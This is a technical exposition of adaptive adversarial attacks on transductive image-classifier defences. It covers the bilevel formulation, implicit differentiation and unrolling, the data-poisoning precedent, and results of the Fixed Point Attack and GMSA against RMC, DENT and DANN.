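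When a defender classifies inputs in a batch, the attacker has to commit to a single set of changes that does damage across all of them, and the defender can use what those changes reveal. The defender may still get a few inputs wrong, but an attack that spoils many at once becomes harder to find. No static classifier has this advantage. Montasser and colleagues consider turning a batch method into a static classifier by filling out a batch around each new input with some of the training examples. This works when there is no attacker, but under attack the method relies on the other inputs in the batch being altered too, and the defender has only unaltered examples to put there. The attacker can also concentrate on the one input that counts.

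This argument assumes that the attacker alters the whole batch. Croce and colleagues also allow for an attacker who controls only one image in it. If that attacker can't see the other images, those images act as a hidden state, and the attacker has to find a change that works whatever else is in the batch.

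## Why attacking a retrained model is a bilevel problem

When the defender learns from the batch, the attacker can't treat the model as given. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem that contains another:

$$\max_{V'\in N(V)} L_a(F^*,V')$$

The model F* comes from the defender's own problem:

$$F^*\in\arg\min_F L_d(F,D,U')$$

As before, V is the test set with its true labels, V′ is the altered version with the same labels, and U′ is V′ without the labels. N(V) contains every version of V the attacker may choose within the budget ε. L_a is the attacker's loss, which is large when a model mislabels the points in V′. L_d is the defender's training loss, which depends on the model F, the labelled training set D and the altered batch U′. F* is a model that minimises L_d. The attacker's maximisation is the outer problem, and the defender's minimisation is the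 inner one.

Against a static model, the attacker only has to maximise L_a(F, V′) with F fixed. That problem splits into a separate one for each input, and PGD can work on them one at a time. The bilevel problem doesn't split, because a change to any input can alter F*, which labels all the others.

Adversarial training is also a nested problem, but its attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. A transductive defender lacks the true labels, so it minimises a substitute for L_a, such as the entropy in DENT. The attacker therefore looks for a batch on which the model that minimises this substitute performs badly when scored against the true labels.

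### An example with a single threshold

Suppose that each input is a number and that the classifier labels it positive if it exceeds a threshold θ. The static model has θ = 0. The defender updates the threshold on each batch by minimising

$$\theta^2+(\theta-m)^2$$

where m is the mean of the batch. The θ² term keeps the threshold near its original value, and the other term pulls it towards the middle of the batch, which is sensible if the batch contains both classes. The derivative is 4θ − 2m, so the minimum is at θ* = m/2. For two inputs, this gives θ* = (x₁ + x₂)/4. The attacker may move each input by up to 0.3.

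Batch A contains −1, which is negative, and 0.2, which is positive. The attacker can fool the static model by lowering 0.2 to −0.1. Against the updated model, the margin of the second input is

$$x_2-\theta^*=0.75\,x_2-0.25\,x_1$$

and the attacker needs to bring it down to zero. The best the attacker can do is to send −0.7 and −0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The threshold has moved to −0.2, so the defender still labels −0.1 as positive. The attacker can't fool the updated model on the other input either.

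Batch B contains 1 and 0.4, both positive. The static model is safe, because the attacker can't push either input below 0.1. But the defender's loss assumes a mixture of classes, so the update moves the threshold up to 0.35 even without an attack. If the attacker sends 1.3 and 0.1, the threshold is again 0.35, and the defender labels the second input as negative, an error the static model would not have made.

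The attacker gains by raising x₁, although this makes x₁ itself easier to label. With a budget of 0.3, lowering x₂ would have been enough. With a budget of 0.06, the attack on Batch B works only if the attacker moves both inputs, and in the right directions:

| What the attacker does | Inputs sent | Updated threshold | Label of the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 and 0.40 | 0.350 | Correct |
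| Lowers both | 0.94 and 0.34 | 0.320 | Correct |
| Lowers the second only | 1.00 and 0.34 | 0.335 | Correct |
| Raises the first, lowers the second | 1.06 and 0.34 | 0.350 | Wrong |

Lowering both inputs is the natural attack on any fixed threshold. It fails here because it also pulls the threshold down.

### Three difficulties for the attacker

Chen and colleagues name three obstacles that an attacker on a static model does not face. The first is that, in their view, the update procedure Γ is far from differentiable. PGD needs to compute how L_a changes when a pixel changes, and part of that effect now passes through a training run. BPDA handled cleaning functions by substituting the identity function, but a procedure that turns a batch into a model has no such simple substitute. Chen and colleagues also considered approximating the training run with neural tangent kernels, a theory that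 describes the training of very wide networks by a simpler formula, but they found no version that covers unlabelled data.

This obstacle is more serious for some defences than for others. In RMC, the test input affects the fine-tuning only by determining which stored examples are nearest. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change that selection, so the derivative through the update is zero until one neighbour replaces another and the model changes abruptly. In DENT, the input enters the training loss directly, and the loss is smooth. DANN has a further complication, because its inner problem trains the feature extractor and the discriminator against each other, and the aim is an equilibrium between them rather than a minimum.

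Another obstacle is that U′ appears in both the attack and the defence. An attacker can easily find a batch that fools a model trained on some other, fixed batch, but fooling a model trained on the same batch is much harder, because each improvement to the attack changes the model it was computed against. This causes the failure in the "lowers both" row of the table.

Finally, F* may be random. Against a defender with private randomness, the attacker has to raise the average loss over the possible random choices r:

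$$\max_{V'\in N(V)}\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[L_a(\Gamma_r(F,D,U'),V')\big]$$

The inner problem can also have several minimisers, and then the formula doesn't determine which model the defender will get. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, describe the two usual conventions, which are to assume either the best minimiser for the outer player, here the attacker (optimistic), or the worst (pessimistic). The defender's minimiser depends on a random seed, not on what suits the attacker, so a good average result across seeds is usually a more realistic goal for the attack.

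### Differentiating through the defender's answer

If L_d is smooth and has a single, well-defined minimum near the current weights, the attacker can calculate how that minimum moves when the batch changes. Write θ*(U′) for the weights of F*. By the chain rule, the total gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dL_a}{dU'}=\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial U'}+\left(\frac{d\theta^*}{dU'}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial\theta}$$

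The direct term is the effect of altering the inputs while the model's weights stay fixed, and it is the only term PGD uses against a static model. The response term is the effect of the changes in the weights that the altered inputs cause.

To find the response, the attacker can use the fact that the gradient of L_d with respect to the weights is zero at the minimum. It has to remain zero as U′ changes and the minimum moves with it:

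$$\nabla_\theta L_d(\theta^*(U'),U')=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to U′ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2L_d}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dU'}+\frac{\partial^2L_d}{\partial\theta\,\partial U'}=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{d\theta^*}{dU'}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2L_d}{\partial\theta^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L_d}{\partial\theta\,\partial U'}$$

The matrix in square brackets is the Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves around the minimum. The implicit function theorem justifies this step if the Hessian has an inverse. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the inverse is large, so a small change to the batch can move the weights a long way.

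In the threshold example, the Hessian is 4 and the mixed derivative is −1 for each input, so each input moves the threshold at a rate of ¼. The margin of x₂ changes directly at a rate of 1 with x₂ and 0 with x₁. Subtracting the threshold's response gives ¾ for x₂ and −¼ for x₁, the coefficients in the margin formula. An attacker who computes only the direct effect has no reason to raise x₁.

If L_a and L_d were the same function, the response term would vanish, because the derivative of L_a with respect to the weights would also be zero at the minimum. Adversarial training relies on the same principle when it updates the weights as though the attack would stay fixed. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, note that ignoring the response can be useful in zero-sum games but doesn't work in general. A transductive defender's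 loss differs from the attacker's, so the response matters here.

The exact formula takes too much computation and memory for large networks. For a network with p weights, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. A network with a million weights, small by current standards, would have a Hessian with a trillion entries. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) describes even storing the Hessian of a modern network as infeasible.

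But the attacker doesn't need the whole matrix, only its inverse multiplied by one vector. Standard software can multiply a vector by the Hessian without ever writing the Hessian down, at a cost proportional to p. Repeated products then give an approximate answer, either by the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations step by step, or by adding up the first terms of a Neumann series. With H for the Hessian and a suitably small α, the series is

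$$H^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^j$$

Lorraine and colleagues used this series to tune millions of hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, together with the network's weights. This took only a few times the memory and computation of ordinary training. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has 393,216 pixel values, so the number of values the attacker can change is not an obstacle in itself. In one of Lorraine and colleagues' experiments, the hyperparameters were the features of a small set of training examples, which is close to what the attacker would adjust.

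*Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* warns that both approximations can be numerically unstable and that the Neumann series requires a careful choice of α. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. DENT+ stops after six steps, and RMC stops when the validation loss no longer falls, so for these defences the formula may describe a model that the defender never reaches.

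### Unrolling the training steps

The alternative is to differentiate the steps that the defender actually takes. If the defender starts from weights θ₀ and uses gradient descent with step size η, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_d(\theta_t,U')$$

In unrolling, the attacker writes out all the defender's T training steps as one long computation and backpropagates the gradient of L_a through them to the pixels. This doesn't require the defender to reach a minimum, so it suits a defence that stops training early.

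In the threshold example, one step of unrolling is enough to show that the attacker should raise x₁. Suppose the defender starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The threshold changes with each input at a rate of 0.1 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.196 after three, approaching the full ¼. One, two and three terms of the Neumann series give the same values. Lorraine and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in this way when the unrolling starts from weights at a local minimum.

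Computing gradients through a long training run takes a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate weights from every step. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided storing them by running training in reverse, recovering each set of weights from the one after it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, object that many training methods can't run in reverse and that reversal loses numerical precision. Their method, REPLAY, saves the weights at a few points and repeats parts of the training to recover the rest. For T training steps, it needs about k·log_k T saved states, where the user chooses k, and 1 + log_k T times the computation of training. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is roughly 40 saved states instead of 10,000,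 for about five times the computation. They used it to calculate exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of weights.

| Way of computing the response | Memory, for p weights and T steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse Hessian | p² | Far too expensive for a neural network |
| Neumann series or conjugate gradient | Proportional to p | Assumes that training reached a minimum, and can be unstable |
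| Unrolling every step | Proportional to p × T | Memory |
| REPLAY | Proportional to p × k·log_k T | Repeats parts of the training, which must be deterministic |
| Unrolling only K steps | Proportional to p × K | Ignores the effect of the other steps |

Engstrom and colleagues weaken the claim that a training run is far from differentiable. They point out that nearly every learning algorithm is a sequence of differentiable operations, so its result is differentiable too. But they also found that with standard training procedures, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, because the final loss changed too abruptly as the training set-up varied. They solved this by redesigning the training procedure to respond more smoothly. An attacker can't redesign Γ, so the most they can do is compute an attack on a smoother imitation of Γ and hope that it also works on the real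 one.

An attack also needs many gradients. A PGD attack with 100 steps would need 100, and if each takes as much computation as five training runs, attacking one batch takes as much as 500 retrainings. This is feasible against the short updates of DENT+, but takes a very large amount of computation against the full retraining of DANN. The attacks that Chen and colleagues built avoid the inner gradient.

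### Hard to solve does not mean hard to attack

Chen and colleagues wrote in their 2021 proposal that bilevel optimisation "seems to raise the difficulty for adaptive attacks". The computational demands described above support this for gradient methods. Results from complexity theory might seem to support the much stronger conclusion that no efficient attack exists.

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. As *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains informally, a problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and few researchers believe that P = NP.

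Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, although a linear problem with only one level is in P. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) credits Robert Jeroslow with the first proof and shows that the problem remains NP-hard even when the outer player controls a single number between 0 and 1. Bolte and colleagues show that bilevel problems built from polynomials are harder still, one step above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes.

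All these results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that solves every bilevel problem quickly, but leave open how hard a typical one is. The proof by Sugishita and Carvalho shows how contrived the hard cases can be. It starts with the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied by some assignment of true and false to its n variables. It then encodes all n values in the base-3 digits of the outer player's one number, and builds an inner problem that decodes them. There is no reason to expect a batch of photographs to encode such a formula. Cryptographers base security on problems that are hard for randomly generated keys, which worst-case hardness alone doesn't guarantee. Nobody has shown that attacking a retrained image classifier is hard in this stronger sense.

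Sugishita and Carvalho give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a local optimum (a solution that no small change can improve) even for their hard cases. PGD often finds no more than a local optimum against a static model. Static neural networks remain vulnerable to attack even though maximising their loss exactly is also intractable in general.

An attacker also needs only a solution that causes enough errors, not the best one. In Batch B, with the budget of 0.3, the second input gets the wrong label whenever x₂ is at most a third of x₁. This is true of 39% of the pairs the attacker may send, so an attacker who picked pairs at random would usually succeed within two tries. The attacker can test any candidate by running Γ on it, which takes one retraining and requires no gradient, though the defender's outcome may differ because of its private randomness.

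For some NP-hard problems, however, even a good approximate solution is hard to find in the worst case. Local search can also fail on bilevel problems in a way that it does not on ordinary ones. Bolte and colleagues prove that two smooth losses can produce an outer objective that jumps. For example, the inner loss (θ² − 1)² − mθ, where m is again the mean of the batch, has one local minimum near θ = −1 and another near θ = +1. As m passes through zero, the lower minimum switches sides and the minimiser jumps from one to the other. The gradient on one side gives an attacker no information about this jump. If the inner loss has a single minimum and curvature bounded away from zero, as in the threshold example, the minimiser changes smoothly with the batch, but the training loss of a neural network rarely meets this condition. Whether attackers can find good solutions in practice is therefore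 an empirical question.

### Data poisoning as a precedent

Attackers have faced a similar problem in data poisoning, where they alter some of a model's training examples to make the trained model fail. The outer problem is to choose the alterations, and the inner problem is to train the model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that early attacks on simple classifiers used this bilevel formulation but had to solve the inner problem exactly, which is infeasible for a deep network.

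Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the exact solution with 60 to 200 steps of gradient descent and differentiated through those steps. On a spam-filtering task with 100 training examples, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error rate to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. They concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other methods.

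Three years later, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, showed that this conclusion had come too early. They wrote that researchers generally thought the bilevel problem "intractable for deep models", and approximated it by unrolling only two training steps. The attacker wants one particular photograph, such as a bird, to receive a chosen wrong label, such as dog, and may alter a small share of the training images. The method works as follows:

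1. Train 24 networks, each to a different stage of training.
2. For each network, unroll two training steps on data that include the altered images, and measure how close the target photograph is to getting the wrong label.
3. Average the result over the 24 networks, and adjust the altered images by its gradient.
4. Train each network a little further, restarting any that has finished from new random weights.
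5. Repeat from step 2, 60 times in all.

The victim then trained a new network from random weights unknown to the attacker. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, this network gave the target the chosen wrong label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. The same images also worked, though less often, on a commercial Google service that hid its network design and training settings. Computing 500 altered images took about six hours on a graphics processor.

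The shortcut had advantages beyond saving time. Huang and colleagues found that images computed on one network overfitted to its weights and failed on new networks. They argue that an exact gradient for one training run would make this worse, and that numerical errors build up over a long unrolling. An attacker facing private randomness needs changes that work on many possible models, so solving the bilevel problem exactly for one of them would be the wrong goal. Later attackers dropped the unrolling as well. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an attack that needs less computation and alters the images so that an ordinary training step on them also moves the model towards the attacker's goal.

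Poisoning is an imperfect precedent for attacks on transductive defences, because the poisoner's task is in some ways harder. The target photograph stays unaltered, so the gradient has no direct term and the attack has to work entirely through the trained weights. An attacker on a transductive defence can alter every input the model will label, so the gradient also has a direct term, which is enough on its own to defeat an ordinary static network.

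However, MetaPoison targeted one chosen photograph at a time, while an attacker on a transductive defence wants many errors in the same batch. Widespread errors have been much harder to cause by poisoning. In 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* still described it as an open question whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice. Engstrom and colleagues later used their exact gradients to lower a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had only lowered it to 91%. The bilevel structure did protect against this kind of poisoning for some years, but it gave less protection once researchers found a better way to compute the gradient.

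### Difficulty for one method of attack

Many defences that relied on obfuscated gradients similarly looked strong because the standard attack had trouble with them. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three sources of this trouble, and retraining can involve all three. Gradients may be missing or wrong, as with RMC's choice of neighbours. They may vary at random, as when the defender draws new weights. Or they may vanish or explode in a long chain of computations, as in an unrolled training run. Croce and colleagues add that BPDA with the identity function can become weaker when a defence runs for many iterations. Of the obstacles Chen and colleagues list, only the model's dependence on the whole batch has no counterpart among Athalye and colleagues' three sources.

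Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a model only appears robust because the attack's optimisation is failing. One is that an attack without gradients does better than one with them. Croce and colleagues used this sign to expose the defence that merely made a static model more confident. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. A third is that the model still labels some inputs correctly when the attack has an unlimited budget.

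The last of these is easy to apply to a transductive defence. With no limit on the changes, the attacker can replace every image in the batch with the same grey square. The defender then has nothing to learn from and, with ten equally common classes, can expect to label only a tenth of the batch correctly, however well the update works. If an unbounded gradient attack leaves accuracy well above 10%, the attack is faulty, and its results at 8/255 are weak evidence of robustness.

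## Adaptive attacks on retrained models and what they found

Only experiments can settle whether attackers find good enough solutions to the bilevel problem. To test this, Chen and colleagues designed two attacks and tried them on RMC, DENT and DANN. In both, the attacker runs the update procedure Γ privately, as often as needed, and uses ordinary PGD on the resulting models, without computing a gradient through the defender's training.

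### The Fixed Point Attack

The simpler attack alternates between attacking a model and rerunning the defence. Chen and colleagues adapted it from work by Lorraine and Duvenaud on tuning hyperparameters. It has five steps:

1. Start with a model F⁽⁰⁾, usually the base model.
2. Hold the weights of the current model F⁽ⁱ⁾ still and use PGD to find an altered batch that fools it.
3. Run Γ on this batch, without its labels, to obtain the next model F⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.
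4. Record the loss of F⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ on the batch that produced it.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, T times in all. Then send the defender the batch with the highest recorded loss.

Step 4 simulates the real defence, in which the defender trains on a batch and then labels it. If T is zero, there is only one round, and the method is an ordinary transfer attack from the base model.

The name refers to the hoped-for outcome, in which the rounds settle on a batch that fools the model it produces. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, because step 2 looks for a batch that fools F⁽ⁱ⁾, while the defender will label that batch with F⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.

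The earlier game with the classifiers Left, which calls points below −½ positive, and Right, which calls points above +½ positive, shows how the attack can cycle. Suppose the defender's update always selects whichever classifier makes fewer errors on the batch. The attacker moves the positives to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong, and the negatives to −1 to fool Left. The update then selects Right, which mislabels only the positives. In the next round the attacker moves the negatives to +1 to fool Right, the update goes back to Left, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Although each batch fools the previous model on every point, the model selected after the update gets only half the points wrong.

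The attacker would do better to move half of the negatives one way and half the other, since both classifiers would then mislabel three quarters of the points. The Fixed Point Attack never produces this split, because the split is not the best attack on either classifier alone.

### One batch against every model so far

The Greedy Model Space Attack, or GMSA, looks for compromises of this kind. It relies on the fact that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. If an altered batch U′ is a good attack, Chen and colleagues reasoned, it should also fool the models that Γ would produce from similar batches. They call this family of models the model space, and they replace the attacker's bilevel problem with

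$$\max_{V'\in N(V)}\;\min_{\bar U\in\mathcal N(U')} L_a\big(\Gamma(F,D,\bar U),V'\big)$$

Here Ū stands for any batch in a neighbourhood 𝒩(U′) of the altered batch U′. The attacker looks for an altered batch that damages even the most resistant of the models trained on these neighbouring batches. Ignoring the defender's random choices, these models include the one the defender will actually train, because U′ lies in its own neighbourhood. An attack therefore does at least as well against the defender's model as it does on the new objective. However, a batch that fools only the exact model trained on it scores poorly on the new objective.

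Solving this problem exactly would be even harder than solving the original one. GMSA approximates it by using the models from its own earlier rounds as the model space. The procedure is the same as in the Fixed Point Attack except for step 2, where the attacker now looks for one batch that fools all the models F⁽⁰⁾ to F⁽ⁱ⁾. There are two versions, one that maximises the average loss over these models (AVG) and one that maximises the smallest loss (MIN):

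$$L_{\mathrm{AVG}}=\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}L_a(F^{(j)},V')\qquad\quad L_{\mathrm{MIN}}=\min_{0\le j\le i}L_a(F^{(j)},V')$$

The two versions can rank batches differently. In the game with Left and Right, the average loss is ¾ whether the attacker sends all the negatives to −1 or splits them. The smallest loss is ½ if they all go to −1 and ¾ if they are split, so only MIN ranks the split higher.

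In practice, the attacker runs PGD on each image separately. AVG adds up the gradients from all the models at each step. According to Chen and colleagues' June 2021 preprint, MIN follows only the gradient of the model with the lowest loss on that image, and takes proportionally more steps to compensate. Working image by image keeps the computation simple, but it prevents the attacker from coordinating changes across the batch, which the split of the negatives requires.

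### From a bilevel problem to a transfer problem

Every model in the collection has fixed weights while PGD runs, so the attacker needs only ordinary gradients and Γ need not be differentiable. This deals with the first of the three difficulties that Chen and colleagues listed.

The second difficulty was that the same batch appears in both the attack and the defence. GMSA loosens this link because the attacker improves the current batch against a fixed collection of models produced from earlier batches. The Fixed Point Attack also keeps its model fixed within a round, but the difficulty returns as soon as the defence runs again. GMSA gives the attacker more reason to expect success against the next model, since the batch has already fooled several models produced in the same way.

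Private randomness, the third difficulty, also becomes easier to handle. Each run of Γ makes new random choices, so the collection is a sample of the models the defender might end up with.

All of this depends on the attack transferring from the models in the collection to the defender's model. Mądry and colleagues showed that transfer attacks are often weaker than direct ones.

GMSA needs much less computation than an attack with exact gradients. With T = 9, the attacker runs Γ ten times. PGD uses one model in the first round, two in the second, and so on up to ten in the last, so 100 steps per round require 5,500 gradients for each image. For a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, this takes roughly as much computation as ten more training runs of DANN. By the earlier estimate, an exact-gradient attack with 100 steps would take as much as 500 retrainings.

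### How the tests were set up

Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, and MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They tested RMC on sequences of 1,000 randomly chosen test images from each collection, and DENT on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. For DANN, they trained a new network on every attacked test set. The attacks ran for ten rounds against RMC and DANN and three against DENT.

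Two of the conditions favoured the defender. The attacker never saw the weights that RMC carried from one input to the next, and the two sides made their random choices separately, so the attacker could simulate the defence but not copy it exactly.

Each defence faced the Fixed Point Attack, both versions of GMSA, and two transfer attacks, in which the attacker ran PGD or AutoAttack on a static model. The static models themselves faced AutoAttack, the best standard test for them, so the comparison is between their robustness under AutoAttack and each defence's robustness under the strongest of the five attacks on it.

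### RMC

The table shows accuracy with RMC, except for the second column, which gives the robust accuracy of the same network without it. "Standard" means the base network had no adversarial training.

| Base network | Static, AutoAttack | Unaltered images | AutoAttack transfer | PGD transfer | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
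| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 44.3% | 90.9% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 39.6% |
| MNIST, standard | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 87.7% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 58.8% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, RMC appeared completely robust to images from a transfer attack. But the Fixed Point Attack reduced its accuracy to 8.5%, and GMSA lowered it by only another half a percentage point.

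The 97.6% accuracy under transferred PGD should have been a warning. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so true robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy on unaltered images, which was 93.1%. The transferred attack raised RMC's accuracy, possibly because RMC's store holds training images that the defender attacked with PGD on the same base network. A test image attacked in the same way would then have neighbours that are unusually informative about its true label.

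RMC also made the adversarially trained networks less robust, by 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost 29 on MNIST. Chen and colleagues repeated the RMC experiments five times with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, the static network averaged 43.6% (standard deviation 1.3 points) and RMC averaged 38.5% under GMSA-AVG (standard deviation 2.1 points). On MNIST, the averages were 87.9% and 57.1%, and RMC's standard deviation was 5.8 points.

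On CIFAR-10, RMC raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 90.9% but lowered its robust accuracy. RMC's fine-tuning may have undone part of the adversarial training. The attacked images in its store were made to fool the network with its original weights, so training on them does not necessarily protect the fine-tuned network.

The Fixed Point Attack probably succeeded because the test input affects RMC's update only through the choice of neighbours. If the attacked image keeps roughly the same neighbours from one round to the next, the model also stays roughly the same, so an attack on the previous model works on the next one.

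Wu and colleagues expected other people's inputs to arrive between the attacker's and change RMC's weights in ways the attacker couldn't follow. The tests by Chen and colleagues don't address this argument, because the attacker supplied the whole sequence of inputs and lacked only the defender's random choices. The preprint leaves out the versions of PGD-Skip with delays or missing inputs, on the grounds that they restrict the attacker. RMC is therefore broken for an attacker who controls all the inputs, but its robustness on a busy public service is less certain.

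Wu and colleagues had also asked whether an attacker could do more damage by altering a sequence of inputs instead of just one. Chen and colleagues altered every input in the sequence, but they computed each attack only to make RMC mislabel that input. An attacker could also use early inputs to push the weights in a direction that makes later inputs easier to attack, but neither group tried this.

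### DENT

Chen and colleagues tested DENT+, the stronger version of DENT, on seven published, adversarially trained networks. Networks A, B and C below come from the same three publications as those in the earlier table of DENT results. The fourth and fifth columns give results for transfer attacks. The last two give the lowest accuracy under any attack, first with the images in their natural order and then sorted by class.

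| Network | Static, AutoAttack | AutoAttack run on DENT+ | AutoAttack transfer | PGD transfer | Lowest, natural order | Lowest, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| B | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| C | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% | 39.1% | 35.0% |
| D | 58.0% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| E | 54.9% | 76.5% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
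| F | 53.6% | 75.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 48.7% |
| G | 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 48.1% |

When AutoAttack ran on the adapting network, as in the original paper, DENT+ appeared to add 21 to 27 percentage points of accuracy. Under the strongest attack, the largest gain was 2.4 points, and network C did slightly worse with DENT+ than without it. Transferred PGD caused almost all of the drop in DENT+'s gains. The Fixed Point Attack and GMSA never lowered accuracy by more than another 0.8 points.

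This PGD attack never ran the defence, but Chen and colleagues had designed its loss with DENT in mind. An ordinary attack can stop once the label is wrong. They instead looked for images that the static network would mislabel with high confidence, because DENT works by minimising entropy, and a confident mistake already has low entropy. With f(x)ₖ for the probability that the network assigns to class k, the quantity to maximise for an image with true label y is

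$$\max_{k\neq y} f(x)_k$$

This is the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class. It is hard to optimise directly, so they ran PGD with a related loss, the difference between the network's raw scores for a wrong class and for the true one. They ran it five times from random starting points against whichever wrong class scored highest, and once against each of the nine wrong classes. Of the 14 resulting images, they kept the one that the network mislabelled with the highest probability.

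Wang and colleagues had already tested plain DENT on images computed against the static network, but they computed those images with AutoAttack, which isn't designed to produce confident mistakes.

The remaining gain of up to 2.4 points may not be real. One point is only ten images in a sample of 1,000, and the static and adapting networks faced different attacks. If the attacks on DENT+ were slightly less effective than AutoAttack is on a static network, that alone could explain the gain.

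Sorting the images by class removed even this gain and left DENT+ below the static network in all seven cases, because the loss function can reward errors when classes are missing from a batch. If a batch contains only five classes and the network labels every image correctly with complete certainty, the loss is −log 5, or about −1.6. The update can lower it to −2.3 by assigning half of the images to classes that aren't in the batch.

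### Why AutoAttack overstated the gains

AutoAttack is a reliable test of static models but a poor source of images for a transfer attack, for two reasons. Croce and colleagues point out that by default it returns the original image if it fails to find an adversarial example or if the model already mislabels the original. It also does nothing to increase the model's confidence in the wrong label once it has succeeded.

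By default, AutoAttack alters only the images on which it succeeds, which has a large effect when the network is robust. Network D labels 85.7% of unaltered images correctly and 58.0% of attacked ones, so AutoAttack succeeds on 27.7% of the images and the defence receives the other 72.3% unaltered. PGD can instead supply its best attempt for every image, and an attempt that just fails on the static network may succeed on the updated one. For one of the nine other defences that Croce and colleagues studied, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2% when a PGD variant that keeps its failed attempts replaced transferred AutoAttack.

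The second habit matters most for DENT, because an image that has barely crossed the boundary between two classes needs only a small change in the weights to cross back.

The main problem with the results for RMC on standard networks was that AutoAttack had crafted the images against weights that the defender no longer used. Neither habit fully explains these results, in which AutoAttack fooled the static model on every image.

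Running AutoAttack directly on DENT+ was even less effective than transferring images it had made on the static network. On network D, accuracy was 78.8% under the direct attack and 64.4% under the transferred one. Wang and colleagues had argued that their defence leaves the attacker with a "stale" gradient, but this affects only an attacker who computes the attack on the adapting network. On the static network, the gradient is up to date at every step, and the attacker faces the update only once, at the end.

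The gap between the two figures also suggests that the evaluation was faulty. An attacker with access to the adapting network can do anything that an attacker without it can, so if a direct attack does worse than a transfer attack, the attacker isn't using that access well. Croce and colleagues recommend making this comparison for test-time defences and computing transfer attacks on several models.

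### DANN and RMC+

Of the three main defences, only DANN resisted both the transfer attacks and the Fixed Point Attack. The second column gives the result for an adversarially trained static network, and the others are for DANN.

| Data | Static, AutoAttack | AutoAttack transfer | PGD transfer | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.9% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 6.2% |
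| CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% | 8.6% |

Before GMSA, DANN looked better than adversarial training on both datasets. GMSA reduced DANN's accuracy to below the 10% expected from random guessing. This fits the weakness described earlier, that the discriminator has no class labels.

The Fixed Point Attack did no better against DANN on MNIST than a single transfer attack. DANN trains a new network from scratch for each batch and removes whatever distinguishes that batch from the training data, so fooling one network does little to help fool the next. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues found that the Fixed Point Attack usually didn't get stronger from round to round, whereas GMSA-MIN did.

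The result for GMSA-AVG on MNIST shows how an attacker's own retraining can mislead. When the attacker retrained DANN on the strongest batch, its accuracy was only 11.0%. The defender trained on the same batch with different random choices and reached 79.4%. Some of the attacker's earlier models had still labelled as much as 71.3% of the batch correctly, but high losses on the easily fooled models made up for this in the average loss.

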